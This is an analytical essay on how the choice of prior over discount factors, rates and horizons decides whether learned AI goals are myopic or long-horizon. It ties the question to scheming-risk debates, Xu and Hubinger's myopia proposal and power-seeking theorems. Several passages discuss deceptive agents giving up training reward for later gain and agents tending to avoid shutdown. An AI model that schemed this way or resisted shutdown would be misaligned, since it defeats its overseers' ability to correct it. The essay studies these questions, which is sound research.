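Exact myopia is a single point, γ = 0, and every smooth prior gives it probability zero. But in any particular environment, a myopic agent's policy is optimal for all discount factors from 0 up to some threshold. This greedy region has positive probability, which depends on the parameterization. For one simple class of environments, it is 9.1% under the uniform prior over γ, about 22% under the log-uniform prior over ρ, and one in ten billion under the uniform prior over H.

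### Every exact value has probability zero

Under the uniform prior over γ, the probability that γ is below 0.01 is 1%, and the probability that it is below 0.0001 is 0.01%. Exact myopia (γ = 0) is less probable than γ falling below any positive threshold, however small, so its probability is zero. A smooth prior over any other variable gives the same answer, because a change of variable only relabels the goals and can't concentrate probability on one of them. On the horizon scale, exact myopia is H = 1, which also has probability zero. On the ρ scale, it is at infinity, so the log-uniform prior over ρ, which stops at 1,000 per step, excludes it.

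The same is true of γ = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and γ = 1. Someone who argues that training will almost never produce a myopic goal, because myopia is one value among infinitely many, has to say the same about a perfectly patient goal. Only a point mass can give an exact value a positive probability. The argument for a point mass must rest on something other than counting values, such as the simplicity of a goal that ignores the future.

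### Why some researchers want myopic agents

Some AI safety researchers would like to build agents at exactly this point. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger consider agents with a "time discount rate of zero", meaning γ = 0. Their main example is an agent that imitates a human one step at a time. It would never imitate badly now to make its job easier later, for instance by giving the human a simple plan because someone carrying out such a plan is easy to imitate. Such an agent appeals to people worried about scheming because it has no reason to give up anything in training for a later gain.

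They illustrate this with a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press it gives up present reward for future reward, as a deceptive agent would, so the aim is to build an agent that reliably presses. An exactly myopic agent normally presses, but so does any agent whose discount factor per episode, γ, is below 0.1, because pressing is worth 1 − 10γ.

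However, an agent with γ = 0 may still refrain from pressing. Suppose it believes that its predecessor in the previous episode reasoned exactly as it does. If it refrains, it can infer that its predecessor also refrained, so it gives up a reward of 1 but avoids a penalty of 10. Or suppose that pressing takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is in. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, it expects to lose more than it gains by pressing, so it refrains.

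A myopic agent can also be unsafe because of what its goal is. It might want not to press the button, and Xu and Hubinger point out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function. A myopic desire to do well in training, for example, would produce an agent that performs well and is still unsafe. They doubt this would happen in practice, because such a goal seems more complicated than most reasonable training objectives and they expect no path of small improvements to lead to it. For the other problems, they suggest a deliberately limited decision theory, under which an agent would always defect against copies of itself and never wonder which step it is in. A commenter on the post thinks that current reinforcement learning, given suitable training environments, already encourages reward-seeking agents to defect in such dilemmas, but still worries about agents that are uncertain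 where they are.

Other people in this debate regard myopia as possible but very unnatural. They argue that it is hard to separate thinking about the long term from caring about it, so nearly all the programs we found early in a search for long-term thinking would also care about the long term. The usual reply is that intelligence and goals can vary independently. For example, a capable agent could always prefer one paperclip now to a hundred a minute from now.

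That paperclip agent need not be exactly myopic. Its preference requires only that γ be below 0.01 per minute, or 0.926 per second. A uniform prior over the discount factor per minute gives such goals a probability of 1%, while a uniform prior over the factor per second gives them 93%. The claim that myopia is unnatural is about where a search through programs tends to end up. If it is right, goals in this whole range should be rare. The zero probability of γ = 0 is no evidence that they are rare.

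### The greedy region

Suppose that in every state of an environment, the action with the highest immediate reward beats each alternative by at least δ, and that the highest and lowest rewards anywhere differ by R. The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Consider any other policy, and the first step at which it departs from the greedy one. The departure costs at least δ at once. From the next step onwards, it can gain at most R per step, and with discounting these gains add up to at most

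γR + γ²R + γ³R + … = γR/(1−γ).

The departure can't pay if this sum is less than δ, so the greedy policy is optimal whenever

γ < δ/(δ+R).

With δ = 0.1 and R = 1, the bound is 0.1/1.1, or 0.091. The corresponding effective horizon is 1 + δ/R, or 1.1 steps.

No higher bound would work for every environment of this kind. Suppose an agent can take 0.1 now and get nothing afterwards, or take nothing now and get 1 at every later step. The second option is worth γ/(1−γ), which reaches 0.1 when γ is about 0.091, the value the bound gives. In most environments, the true threshold is higher than the bound. In the button example, pressing earns 1 more right away than refraining and rewards range from −10 to 1, so the bound is 1/12, or about 0.083, while the true threshold is 0.1. When the choice is between 1 now and 2 in ten steps, an agent acts like a myopic one for every γ up to about 0.933.

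The table gives the probability of three such regions, using the ranges of the standard case. The last column is for the earlier example of a system that can give up 1 unit now for a 10% chance of 1,000 units after 1,000 steps. The system turns down this bet, as an exactly myopic agent would, if γ is below 0.9954.

| Probability spread evenly over | Any environment with δ = 0.1 and R = 1 (γ < 0.091) | 1 now or 2 in ten steps (γ < 0.933) | The scheming bet (γ < 0.9954) |
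|---|---|---|---|
| γ | 9.1% | 93.3% | 99.5% |
| H | 1 in 10 billion | 1.4 in 100 million | 2.2 in 10 million |
| ln H | 0.46% | 13% | 26% |
| ln ρ | 22% | 35% | 45% |

The first column understates how much of the scale is harmless, because its bound allows for large rewards from the next step onwards. If the rewards of scheming are far in the future, a goal with a horizon of a couple of hundred steps can still lead to the myopic choice. The two logarithmic priors give such goals a probability between a quarter and a half, although both give exact myopia a probability of zero.

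The 22% figure also depends on the highest discount rate we allow. The bound γ < 0.091 corresponds to ρ above 2.4 per step. If the upper limit on ρ were 1 per step, the greedy region would have no probability, and if the limit were 10^6, the region would have about 37%. The 9.1% figure depends on the unit of time. If we spread probability evenly over the discount factor per ten steps, it falls to about 4 in 100 billion.

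The greedy region shrinks as we require myopic behaviour in more environments. An agent with γ = 0.001, offered a reward of 0.0005 now or 1 at the next step, values the later reward at 0.001 and waits, while an exactly myopic agent takes the 0.0005. Any agent with positive γ also waits when offered γ/2 now or 1 at the next step. If we require myopic behaviour in every possible environment, only γ = 0 qualifies, so the region is a single point.

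The prior determines how quickly the region loses probability as δ shrinks. If δ falls from 0.1 to 0.001 while R stays at 1, the probability drops from 9.1% to 0.1% under the uniform prior over γ, and from 0.46% to about 0.005% under the log-uniform prior over H. Under the log-uniform prior over ρ, it drops only from 22% to 18%. It is above 15% even when δ is one millionth, because a discount factor of one millionth corresponds to a ρ of only about 14 per step.

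This makes it hard to train for exact myopia by rewarding myopic behaviour. A system that always presses the button in training could have γ = 0 or γ = 0.05 per episode. With γ = 0.05, it would stop pressing if the penalty rose from 10 to more than 20. According to one reply in the discussion of *Open Problems with Myopia*, encouraging myopia through behavioural incentives is extremely difficult, if not impossible, without a better understanding of what training favours.

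### How many policies can be best at each discount factor

The greedy bound depends only on the rewards, not on how actions change the state of the environment. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) proved a theorem about what happens beyond this bound. They wanted to explain why planning with a shorter horizon can reduce overfitting, where a planner relies too heavily on a model built from little data. They work with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In each state, the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state according to transition probabilities.

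They fix the states, the actions and the reward for each action in each state, and let the transition probabilities vary freely. For a given γ, they count every policy that is optimal under at least one choice of transition probabilities. Their Theorem 1 makes three claims about this count:

1. At γ = 0, there is exactly one such policy, provided that every state has a single best immediate action.
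2. A policy that can be optimal at one value of γ can also be optimal at any higher value below 1, so the set of policies never shrinks as γ rises.
3. For some γ below 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, provided that some state's best reward is lower than another's.

The first claim holds because an exactly myopic agent ignores where its actions lead. To prove the second, Jiang and colleagues slow the environment down. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5. If we change the environment so that the agent stays where it is with probability 8/9 at each step, the slowdown offsets the extra patience of an agent with γ = 0.9. Every policy's value is then five times what it was at γ = 0.5 in the original environment, so the policies are ranked the same way and the same policy is optimal.

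For almost any policy, the third proof constructs an environment in which that policy is optimal when γ is close enough to 1. The environment has two states that the agent can never leave, one with the highest reward available and one whose best reward is lower. In every other state, following the policy leads to the better of the two, and any other action leads to the worse one. Following the policy may mean less reward now, but it gives more at every later step. As γ approaches 1, the total of those later gains grows without limit and outweighs any immediate loss. If the two states differ by 0.1 in reward per step and no immediate loss exceeds 1, a γ above 0.909 is enough.

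An environment with ten states and two actions has 2^10 = 1,024 policies. Only one can be optimal at γ = 0, and at least 2^8 = 256 can be optimal when γ is high enough. Jiang and colleagues describe |A|^(|S|−2) as "almost all" of the policies, but the guaranteed share is 1/|A|², which is a quarter here and would be a sixteenth with four actions. The greedy bound holds for all transition probabilities, so their count of one applies to a region that extends from γ = 0 to at least δ/(δ+R).

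The theorem depends on a fixed reward function. Jiang and colleagues note that if the reward could vary along with the transitions, every policy could be optimal at every γ. Even at γ = 0, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding exactly the actions it takes, as Xu and Hubinger also observe about myopic utility functions. The counting argument for scheming lets the content of the goal vary, so the theorem doesn't show that myopic goals produce fewer kinds of behaviour overall. The theorem also counts policies rather than goals, so patient goals aren't 256 times as likely just because 256 policies can be optimal for a patient agent and only one for a myopic agent.

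### The patient end of the scale

Perfect patience is also a single point when we consider all environments and a region when we consider only one. In 1962 David Blackwell proved that every finite Markov decision process has at least one policy that stays optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) define the Blackwell threshold, a discount factor above which every optimal policy is of this kind, so further patience doesn't change what the agent should do.

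The threshold always lies below 1 because the ranking of policies changes at only finitely many values of γ. With finitely many states, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the difference between two policies' values is either always zero or zero at only finitely many discount factors. There are also finitely many pairs of policies to compare, so above some γ less than 1 their order no longer changes. The same reasoning near γ = 0 shows that every finite environment has a greedy region, even if some actions tie for the best immediate reward. A slightly patient agent then uses later rewards to break the tie, but still picks an action that a myopic agent could have picked.

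The patient region can be extremely narrow in γ. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, bound it using three properties of the environment: the number of states n, the largest reward W in absolute value (rewards are whole numbers) and the common denominator M of the transition probabilities. They state their results for an interest rate that equals 1/(H−1), so the results convert directly to horizons. The horizon at the threshold is never more than

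1 + 4W·M^(n−1)·C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋),

where C is the binomial coefficient. For some environments, it is at least 1 + (2W−1)·M^(n−1).

The environment behind the second figure is a row of states. In the first state, the agent can stay put for zero reward or take a penalty of 2W−1 to try to move along the row. Each move succeeds with probability 1/M, and a failure sends the agent back to the start. The last state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With ten states, M = 10 and W = 1, an attempt carries a penalty of 1 and has a one in a billion chance of reaching the end. Reaching the end is worth about H to an agent with horizon H, so the attempt is worthwhile only for agents with horizons above about a billion steps.

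In the standard case, the priors over H allow no horizon above 10^9 steps. Every goal in their range would lead the agent to stay put, although every sufficiently patient agent should make the attempt. If we remove one state from the row, the threshold falls to about 10^8 steps. The patient region then has a probability of one in 100 million under the uniform prior over γ, 90% under the uniform prior over H, 11% under the log-uniform prior over H and 8% under the log-uniform prior over ρ.

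For ten states, the general bound of Allamigeon and colleagues puts the threshold horizon at no more than about 1.8 trillion steps, roughly 1,800 times the horizon in their example. They leave open whether any environment comes closer to the bound. Their bound is already much tighter than the general formula in Grand-Clément and Petrik, which for ten states guarantees only that the patient region is wider than roughly 10^(−550) on the γ scale. The worst known examples rely on chance, and when every action has only one possible outcome, the known thresholds approach 1 more slowly as the number of states grows.

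Perfectly patient behaviour in every environment requires γ = 1. An agent with γ = 0.999 prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 2 in a thousand steps, and an agent with any other γ below 1 makes the same choice if the delay is long enough.

### Behaviour can switch back

As γ rises, an agent can switch away from the myopic choice and then back to it. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe a fork where the left branch gives 10 at once and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The left branch is worth 10 at every γ, and the right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ². A myopic agent goes left because the right branch gives no immediate reward. A perfectly patient agent also goes left, because the gain and the loss on the right cancel when γ = 1. Going right is better only when γ is between 0.276 and 0.724.

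Seeing an agent go left therefore tells an observer little about its patience. Under the uniform prior over γ, 55% of goals lead left, split evenly between impatient and patient goals. Under the log-uniform prior over H, 95% lead left, and nearly all of those are patient. The greedy policy is optimal in two separate regions here, and the one far from γ = 0 can be much larger.

There can be any number of switches. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that for any sequence of discount factors, there is an environment with two actions in which the best action changes at each of them. In their six-state example, the best action changes at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. One action has a constant value of 1. The value of the other is a polynomial in γ whose coefficients are the rewards along the way, so they can choose rewards that make it cross 1 at whichever discount factors they want.

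When all outcomes are certain, Descartes' rule of signs, a result about the roots of polynomials, limits how often the preference can switch as γ rises. If we subtract one option's rewards from the other's at each step, the preference can switch at most as many times as the differences change sign. For the fork, the differences are −10, 50 and −50, which change sign twice. In a second example from Samiei and colleagues, the left branch again gives 10 at once, while the right branch is worth 200γ⁴, equivalent to a reward of 200 four steps later. The sign changes once, and the choice switches once, at γ = 0.473. A choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later always has a single switching point, so experimenters can use it to estimate γ.

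If scheming brings losses now and only gains later, it appeals more to agents the more patient they are. If the gains are followed by further losses, scheming might appeal to moderately patient agents but not to very patient ones. In that case, we can't reliably infer the share of goals that would motivate scheming from the share of long-horizon goals, even if we know the right prior.

### Power-seeking theorems at a given discount factor

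Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and an agent that maximises average reward will tend to avoid being shut down. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the average value an agent could obtain from a state across many reward functions.

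Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any assignment of rewards to states and considering every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. If one action leads to a copy of everything another offers, plus something more, then under certain conditions at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second. They acknowledge in a footnote that this gives each shuffled version equal weight, though some may be likelier in practice.

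These theorems treat γ as a variable without assigning it a probability distribution. The results for actions that keep options open cover every γ from 0 to 1, but require symmetries that the paper describes as hard to satisfy. The results that apply to many ordinary environments, including the one about shutdown, cover only γ = 1, where the agent maximises average reward. The paper conjectures that optimal policies also tend to seek power by accumulating resources when γ is close to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik's work partly connects the results at γ = 1 to values just below it, since every policy that is optimal above the Blackwell threshold also maximises average reward. But that threshold varies with the reward function and can be extremely close to 1.

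A simplified version of their main example shows how the tendency depends on γ. An agent chooses between a left corridor, which leads to a single final state, and a right corridor, which leads to a choice of three. Every state, including the corridors, has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent stays forever in the final state it reaches. At γ = 0 only the corridors' rewards matter, so going right is optimal for half of the reward functions. If each corridor is one step long, the share rises to 67.5% at γ = 0.5 and approaches 75% as γ approaches 1, because the best of the four final states is on the right three times in four.

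The share of all goals that favour going right is the average of these figures over a prior for γ. With corridors one step long, this share is between 65% and 75% under all four priors of the standard case, so the choice of prior makes little difference. With corridors 1,000 steps long, it is barely above 50% under the uniform prior over γ and close to 75% under the uniform prior over H. When the benefits of a choice are that remote, we can't determine whether most goals favour power just by counting reward functions, because the tendency almost disappears under the uniform prior over γ.

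## Is there a reason to prefer one parameterization?

There are good reasons to spread probability evenly over the logarithm of patience in the middle of the scale, where horizons run from tens of steps to perhaps millions. But no argument determines how much probability to give goals that are almost completely myopic or almost perfectly patient. Whether most goals are long-horizon depends on that amount, so preferring a logarithmic scale isn't enough to determine whether they are.

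### Bertrand's paradox

Choosing a prior over discount rates raises the same problem as Bertrand's paradox about random chords, because in both cases the answer depends on which variable we spread probability evenly over. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, Shackel argues that there are exactly two ways to resolve the paradox. One is to distinguish several problems that share the same wording, and the other is to find something that makes the single problem well posed.

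For discount rates, distinguishing the problems would mean asking what share of goals are patient separately for each training process. That is sensible once we have evidence about a process, but we would be giving up on a prior that comes before the evidence. To make the problem well posed, we would need to find a feature of the problem that singles out one variable.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought symmetry could provide such a feature. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he imagines tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. Bertrand's question doesn't mention the circle's size or position, so if it has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on either. Picking the chord's endpoints uniformly around the circumference fails this test, because chords that are uniform in this sense on one circle are not uniform on a smaller circle inside it. Picking the midpoint uniformly over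 the disc fails when the circle moves slightly. Only picking the chord's distance from the centre uniformly passes, and it gives 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the 128 successful tosses matched the predicted distribution of chord lengths.

The prediction holds only if the thrower is too unskilled to aim. As Jaynes says, a precise machine could produce any distribution of chords. Training seems closer to the machine, because it applies systematic pressure over one length of time, the episode. So even if symmetry determines which prior over discount rates an ignorant observer should hold, the discount rates produced by repeated training runs may not follow that prior.

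Drory (2015) makes a more basic objection in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*. He shows that Jaynes's method can produce every answer to Bertrand's question that indifference can, because the same symmetries can take different mathematical forms depending on how one selects the chord. He considers the method useful for deriving distributions, but only after someone has specified the selection procedure.

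### If the unit of time is arbitrary

A discount rate has a unit, and *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) works out what symmetry implies for an unknown rate. Jaynes imagines two observers who time the same process with watches that run at different speeds. For discount rates, one observer might count in seconds and the other in minutes. A goal with a rate of ρ per second has a rate of 60ρ per minute. If the first observer's prior density is f and the second's is g, they agree about the goals only if f(ρ) = 60g(60ρ).

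Now suppose that neither observer knows anything about the timescale. They then have the same information, and Jaynes requires people with the same information to assign the same probabilities, so f and g must be the same function. Since the second unit could have been any multiple q of the first,

f(ρ) = q f(qρ) for every q > 0.

Differentiating with respect to q and setting q = 1 gives f(ρ) + ρf′(ρ) = 0. The only solutions are f(ρ) = c/ρ for constant c, which is the log-uniform prior over ρ. It gives rates from 0.01 to 0.02 per second the same probability as rates from 0.01 to 0.02 per minute.

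The statistician Harold Jeffreys had recommended the same density for positive quantities because it takes the same form for a quantity and for any power of it. The reciprocal 1/ρ is the delay after which an outcome keeps 37% of its weight, so a log-uniform prior over the rate is also log-uniform over this delay. Jaynes thought the density was justified only if the quantity was also a scale, meaning that a change of unit multiplies it by a constant. The discount factor is not a scale, because going from seconds to minutes turns γ into γ^60. The effective horizon H is not quite a scale either, because it can't fall below one step, however long the step is. Jaynes's argument therefore supports a uniform prior over ln ρ, but over ln H only where horizons are much longer than a step.

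Carlsmith's distinction between model time and calendar time is some reason to think that the unit of time is arbitrary for a learned goal. He points out that a simulated environment may run at varying speeds, and that a model may have no clear sense of time while its goals are forming. He also worries that his own emphasis on episodes makes them seem a more natural unit for a model's motives than they are. Suppose a model discounts by 0.999 per token, which gives it a horizon of about 1,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, that horizon lasts 20 seconds. On hardware ten times as fast, it lasts two seconds, although the goal hasn't changed.

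Control engineers also treat the discount factor per step as secondary. For example, Holme and colleagues set γ = 1 − Δt/T to keep the horizon T fixed whatever the step length Δt. For most of their controllers, they chose T = 10 to match the time the engine takes to refuel after a detonation wave passes. Their practice supports the idea that the step length is arbitrary, but it also shows that a task can have its own timescale.

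Uncertainty about the unit of time can turn an even spread over γ into something close to an even spread over ln ρ. Suppose the model's discount factor per unit of its own time is uniform between 0 and 1, but we don't know how long that unit is. If one unit lasts u steps, the long-horizon share for an episode of L steps is 1 − e^(−u/L). For L = 1,000, the share is 0.1% if the unit is known to be one step. If u could be anything from one step to a million, with equal probability for each factor of ten, the average share is 54%. This calculation is partly circular, because it already spreads the unit logarithmically. The result also depends heavily on the range of possible units. If no unit could be longer than 1,000 steps, the average share would be 12%.

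### Whether the token or the episode is a natural unit

Jaynes counts us as completely ignorant of scale only if changing the scale wouldn't make the problem look different to us in any way. Anyone who knows how a language model works doesn't meet this standard. The model produces one token at a time, so it can't choose between outcomes half a token apart. A horizon of three tokens is also plainly short, whereas a horizon of three unspecified units could be short or long.

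The episode is a more serious problem for the argument, because we already know its length when we ask whether H exceeds L. A change of unit then alters two numbers, the rate ρ and the episode length L, and leaves their product unchanged. Symmetry now allows any prior of the form

f(ρ) = L g(ρL),

where g is any probability density over the product. For example, we could spread probability evenly over γ^L, the weight that remains after a whole episode. Observers with different clocks would agree about this prior as well, and it makes 63% of goals long-horizon for any reasonably long episode. A different g could make the share 5% or 95%. Jaynes notes a similar limit on his method, which determines a prior only partly when there are more unknown quantities than symmetries.

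To recover the density 1/ρ, we have to assume that the episode length gives no information about the goal's discount rate. Symmetry can't establish this assumption, because it is a claim about training. It could be true of a goal that the model picked up from human writing, where people care about both the near and distant future, but it is less plausible for a goal that formed because it earned reward within the episode.

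A natural unit weakens the case for a scale-invariant prior less at horizons far from that unit. Jaynes says his reasoning still applies over whatever range we really are ignorant of. Knowing about tokens and episodes gives us little reason to treat horizons of ten million tokens differently from horizons of a hundred million, so assigning equal probability to equal ratios remains a sensible default there. But the argument is weakest around H = L, the threshold that separates long-horizon goals from the rest.

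### Infinite probability at both ends

The density 1/ρ has another drawback. Its integral between rates a and b is ln(b/a), which grows without limit as a approaches zero (the patient end) or as b increases (the myopic end), so the long-horizon share is undefined until we cut off both ends. The share is then the fraction of the remaining range, measured in factors of ten, that lies on the patient side of the threshold, which is why it was 50% in the standard case.

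Jaynes regarded the infinity as harmless because no real problem stays the same when rescaled from the size of an atom to the size of the galaxy, so the true range is always finite. He used the density 1/ρ as a starting point, to be combined with whatever definite information is available by the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution consistent with that information. For instance, if we knew the mean and variance of ln ρ, the result would be a bell curve over ln ρ. Suppose the curve has a standard deviation of one factor of ten and L is 1,000 steps. Then 16% of goals are long-horizon if the curve is centred at a horizon of 100 steps, and 84% are if it is centred at 10,000. Maximum entropy gives the curve's shape, but we would need to know something about learned goals to locate its centre.

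At the myopic end, the density also puts a lot of probability on rates that lead to nearly the same behavior. It gives rates between 10 and 1,000 per step the same probability as horizons between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, because each range spans two factors of ten. But an agent with a rate of 10 already gives the next step a weight of only 0.00005, so agents with rates in the first range would behave alike in almost any environment. Agents with horizons in the second range would behave very differently from one another.

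### Jeffreys' rule

Jeffreys also proposed a general rule that takes account of how easily we could tell neighbouring values apart. It makes the density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes as the unknown quantity changes. We get the same distribution over goals whether we do the calculation for γ, ρ or H, so the rule seems to remove the need to prefer one parameterization. However, it requires a probability model for some data.

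We can get one by treating γ as a continuation probability, the chance that things go on for one more step, as in the derivation of discounting from risk by Fedus and colleagues. The data are then lifetimes. The probability that a process ends at step n is γ^(n−1)(1−γ), and its logarithm is

(n−1) ln γ + ln(1−γ).

The Fisher information is the expected value of minus the second derivative of this expression with respect to γ. Minus the second derivative is (n−1)/γ² + 1/(1−γ)², and the average of n − 1 is γ/(1−γ), so the information is

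1/(γ(1−γ)) + 1/(1−γ)² = 1/(γ(1−γ)²).

The square root of the Fisher information gives the prior density 1/((1−γ)√γ). Sun and Berger (2008) derive the equivalent prior from the one for a single trial in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*. If p is the chance that a trial succeeds, the single-trial prior is 1/√(p(1−p)). Waiting for a success takes 1/p trials on average, and multiplying the single-trial prior by the square root of this average gives 1/(p√(1−p)). With p = 1 − γ, this is the same density.

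In terms of the horizon, the density is 1/√(H(H−1)), which is nearly 1/H once H is above ten or so. At long horizons, Jeffreys' rule therefore agrees with Jaynes's argument. They differ near exact myopia. There, the Jeffreys density over γ rises without limit as γ approaches zero, but its integral near zero is finite, so it needs no cutoff. In terms of ρ, the density is 1/(2 sinh(ρ/2)), which is close to 1/ρ for low rates and falls off exponentially for high ones.

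The patient end still needs a cutoff, because the total weight up to a long horizon H is about ln(4H), which grows without limit. With a cutoff at H_max, the share of goals with horizons longer than L is 1 − ln(4L)/ln(4H_max). In the standard case, with L = 1,000 and H_max = 10^9, this share is 62.5%, slightly below the 66.7% for an even spread over ln H. Most goals are long-horizon only if H_max exceeds 4L², which is four million steps here.

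These results depend on which experiment we imagine. Suppose we watch a fixed number of steps and count how many continue, instead of waiting for the process to end. Jeffreys' rule then gives the density 1/√(γ(1−γ)), which has a finite integral without any cutoff and makes only 2% of goals long-horizon. Statisticians have long known that the rule depends on the experiment. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) gives the example of two people who each find that 10 of 100 events pass a test. One decided in advance to look at 100 events, while the other used a different rule for when to stop. Their data support the same conclusions about the pass rate, yet Jeffreys' rule gives them different priors. According to *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017), people choose Jeffreys' prior for properties such as invariance, rather than to express a real belief that some values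 are likelier than others.

Nobody would perform either experiment on a learned goal. To measure how patient a model is, an experimenter would offer it choices between sooner and later rewards. If all the delays were ten steps and the choices were slightly noisy, she could distinguish γ = 0.9 from γ = 0.95, because the later reward would keep 35% of its value in the first case and 60% in the second. She could hardly distinguish 0.9999 from 0.99999, because the reward would keep 99.9% and 99.99%. Jeffreys' rule would then put little probability on long horizons, but it would put much more there if the delays were a million steps. The rule removes the choice of variable, but it requires us to choose an experiment, and the timescale of any experiment we choose will affect the prior.

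Jaynes derives another prior for an unknown probability of success. He imagines a large population whose members have been given conflicting information, and calls it completely ignorant if new evidence that multiplies everyone's odds by the same number leaves the overall distribution of beliefs unchanged. This requires the density 1/(θ(1−θ)), where θ is the probability. Applied to γ, this prior spreads probability evenly over ln(H−1) and is infinite at both ends. It agrees with the density 1/ρ for long horizons, but becomes uniform over ρ at high rates. So Jaynes's method gives one prior if we regard patience as a rate and another if we regard it as a probability, although every γ corresponds to exactly one ρ. Drory found the same kind of ambiguity in the method's treatment of Bertrand's question.

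Jaynes's derivation explains why a uniform prior over γ is odd. Updating his ignorance prior on one success and one failure gives a uniform distribution, so treating all discount factors as equally likely is reasoning as if one step had already been seen to continue and another to end. Those two observations are enough to make a horizon of 1,000 steps very unlikely.

### Simplicity and the two extremes

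A chemist who finds that one sample of an unknown compound dissolves in water will expect every other sample to dissolve too. Jaynes uses this example to show that some questions have all-or-nothing answers, which a uniform prior between 0 and 1 handles badly. Patience may also be all-or-nothing, since a goal could apply to all times or only to the present. A prior that favours simple goals would put a point mass on each of these extremes.

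The usual version of this argument favours patience. "Collect coins until midnight" is a more complex goal than "collect coins" because it adds an end time. If training favours simple goals, the reasoning goes, it should favour the one without an end time. This would help explain Carlsmith's suspicion that goals have no time limits by default.

But exact myopia is short to describe too. Neither "make this answer honest" nor "take the largest reward available now" specifies a duration. Carlsmith reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher who has made simplicity arguments for scheming, wrote with others that minimising next-token prediction error is about as simple as the simplest possible long-term goals. Carlsmith is puzzled about why that goal should be much simpler than getting reward on the episode. Still, if Hubinger is right, a model could have a very simple goal that gives it no stake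 in the distant future.

The ratio between the two point masses depends on the language we use to describe goals. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the program needed to write out what a network does, and Carlsmith points out that this length depends on the programming language. Theorists often set the problem aside because any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so lengths differ by at most a constant. Carlsmith isn't sure when that constant matters, but it can easily determine the result when we compare two very short descriptions.

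If each additional bit of description halves a goal's probability, the odds of perfect patience against exact myopia depend on the language used to describe goals. In one language, a goal applies at all times unless we add "at this step only", which takes 5 bits, so perfect patience is 32 times as likely as exact myopia. In another, a goal applies only at the present step unless we add "and at every later step", which also takes 5 bits, so the odds are reversed. If the two extremes together have 60% of the probability and the remaining 40% follows Jeffreys' prior for lifetimes, the long-horizon share is 83% in the first language and 27% in the second. Both languages seem reasonable, and we don't know which is closer to how a network represents its goals.

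### The cost of writing down a deadline

Between the extremes, a preference for simplicity leads to something like a logarithmic spread. Writing a number n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, which is about 10 bits for a deadline of a thousand steps and 20 for a million. If every bit halves the probability, a deadline of n steps has a probability proportional to 1/n. There are about twice as many numbers between 2,000 and 4,000 as between 1,000 and 2,000, but each is about half as likely, so the two ranges get about the same total probability. A goal that gives full weight to the next n steps and none to later ones has weights that sum to n, so we can count its effective horizon as n.

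This calculation leaves out the cost of showing where the number stops. A program that reads the digits needs to know how many there are, so the description must also give the length of the number, and then the length of that length, and so on. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen used this idea to define a prior for whole numbers, in which the probability of n is proportional to

1/(n × log₂ n × log₂ log₂ n × …),

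where the product includes only the factors that are greater than one. The extra factors make the probabilities sum to one, so the prior needs no cutoff.

Together, the small corrections for marking the end of a number shift a lot of probability towards short deadlines, turning a long-horizon majority into a minority. A deadline of one step has a probability of 35%, and deadlines over 1,000 steps have a total probability of only 20%. Most of that 20% is on deadlines beyond a billion steps, since the range from a thousand to a billion has only about 3%. The prior is still nearly log-uniform in the sense that its probability per factor of ten changes slowly. It falls by a factor of five, from 1.1% for deadlines between 1,000 and 10,000 steps to 0.2% for those between 100 million and a billion. Under an even spread over γ, it would fall by a factor of 100,000 between the same two ranges.

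The same scheme must also assign a probability to goals with no deadline. If specifying "no deadline" takes one bit, such goals get half of the probability, and the long-horizon share rises from 20% to 60%. If it takes three bits, the share is about 30%. If the language allows shorthand, round deadlines would get extra probability, including some extremely long ones, because an expression like "two to the power of twenty" is much shorter than most numbers near a million.

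Counting the values a computer can represent doesn't avoid the choice of variable. A 32-bit floating-point number has the same number of possible values in each doubling from about 10^(−38) to 10^38. If a network stored its discount rate ρ in this format and we counted every possible value equally, we would get a log-uniform prior with both cutoffs set by the format, and 46% of goals would have H above 1,000. If it stored γ instead, most of the possible values between 0 and 1 would be close to 0, and under 0.002% of goals would have H above 1,000. Networks probably don't store their discount rates as single numbers, so this example is only an illustration.

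It is also unclear how much a few bits matter to training. Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses, and the most convincing reason he finds for training to favour simple algorithms is that they free parameters for other work. He estimates that if a model can choose among 2^50 concepts as possible goals, specifying one takes at most about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, this is one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model. At the same rate, a deadline of a million steps takes about 20 parameters, so dropping it would free almost no capacity. But if each bit halves the probability, those 20 bits make a goal a million times less likely. Which view is closer to the truth depends partly on how often a network's random initial weights already produce simple functions.

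### Logarithmic spacing in practice

*Never Give Up* (2020) describes another agent for Atari games, which learns up to 32 related policies with one network. Some of the policies explore more than others, and the designers spaced the policies' discount factors evenly in log(1−γ), as in Agent57.

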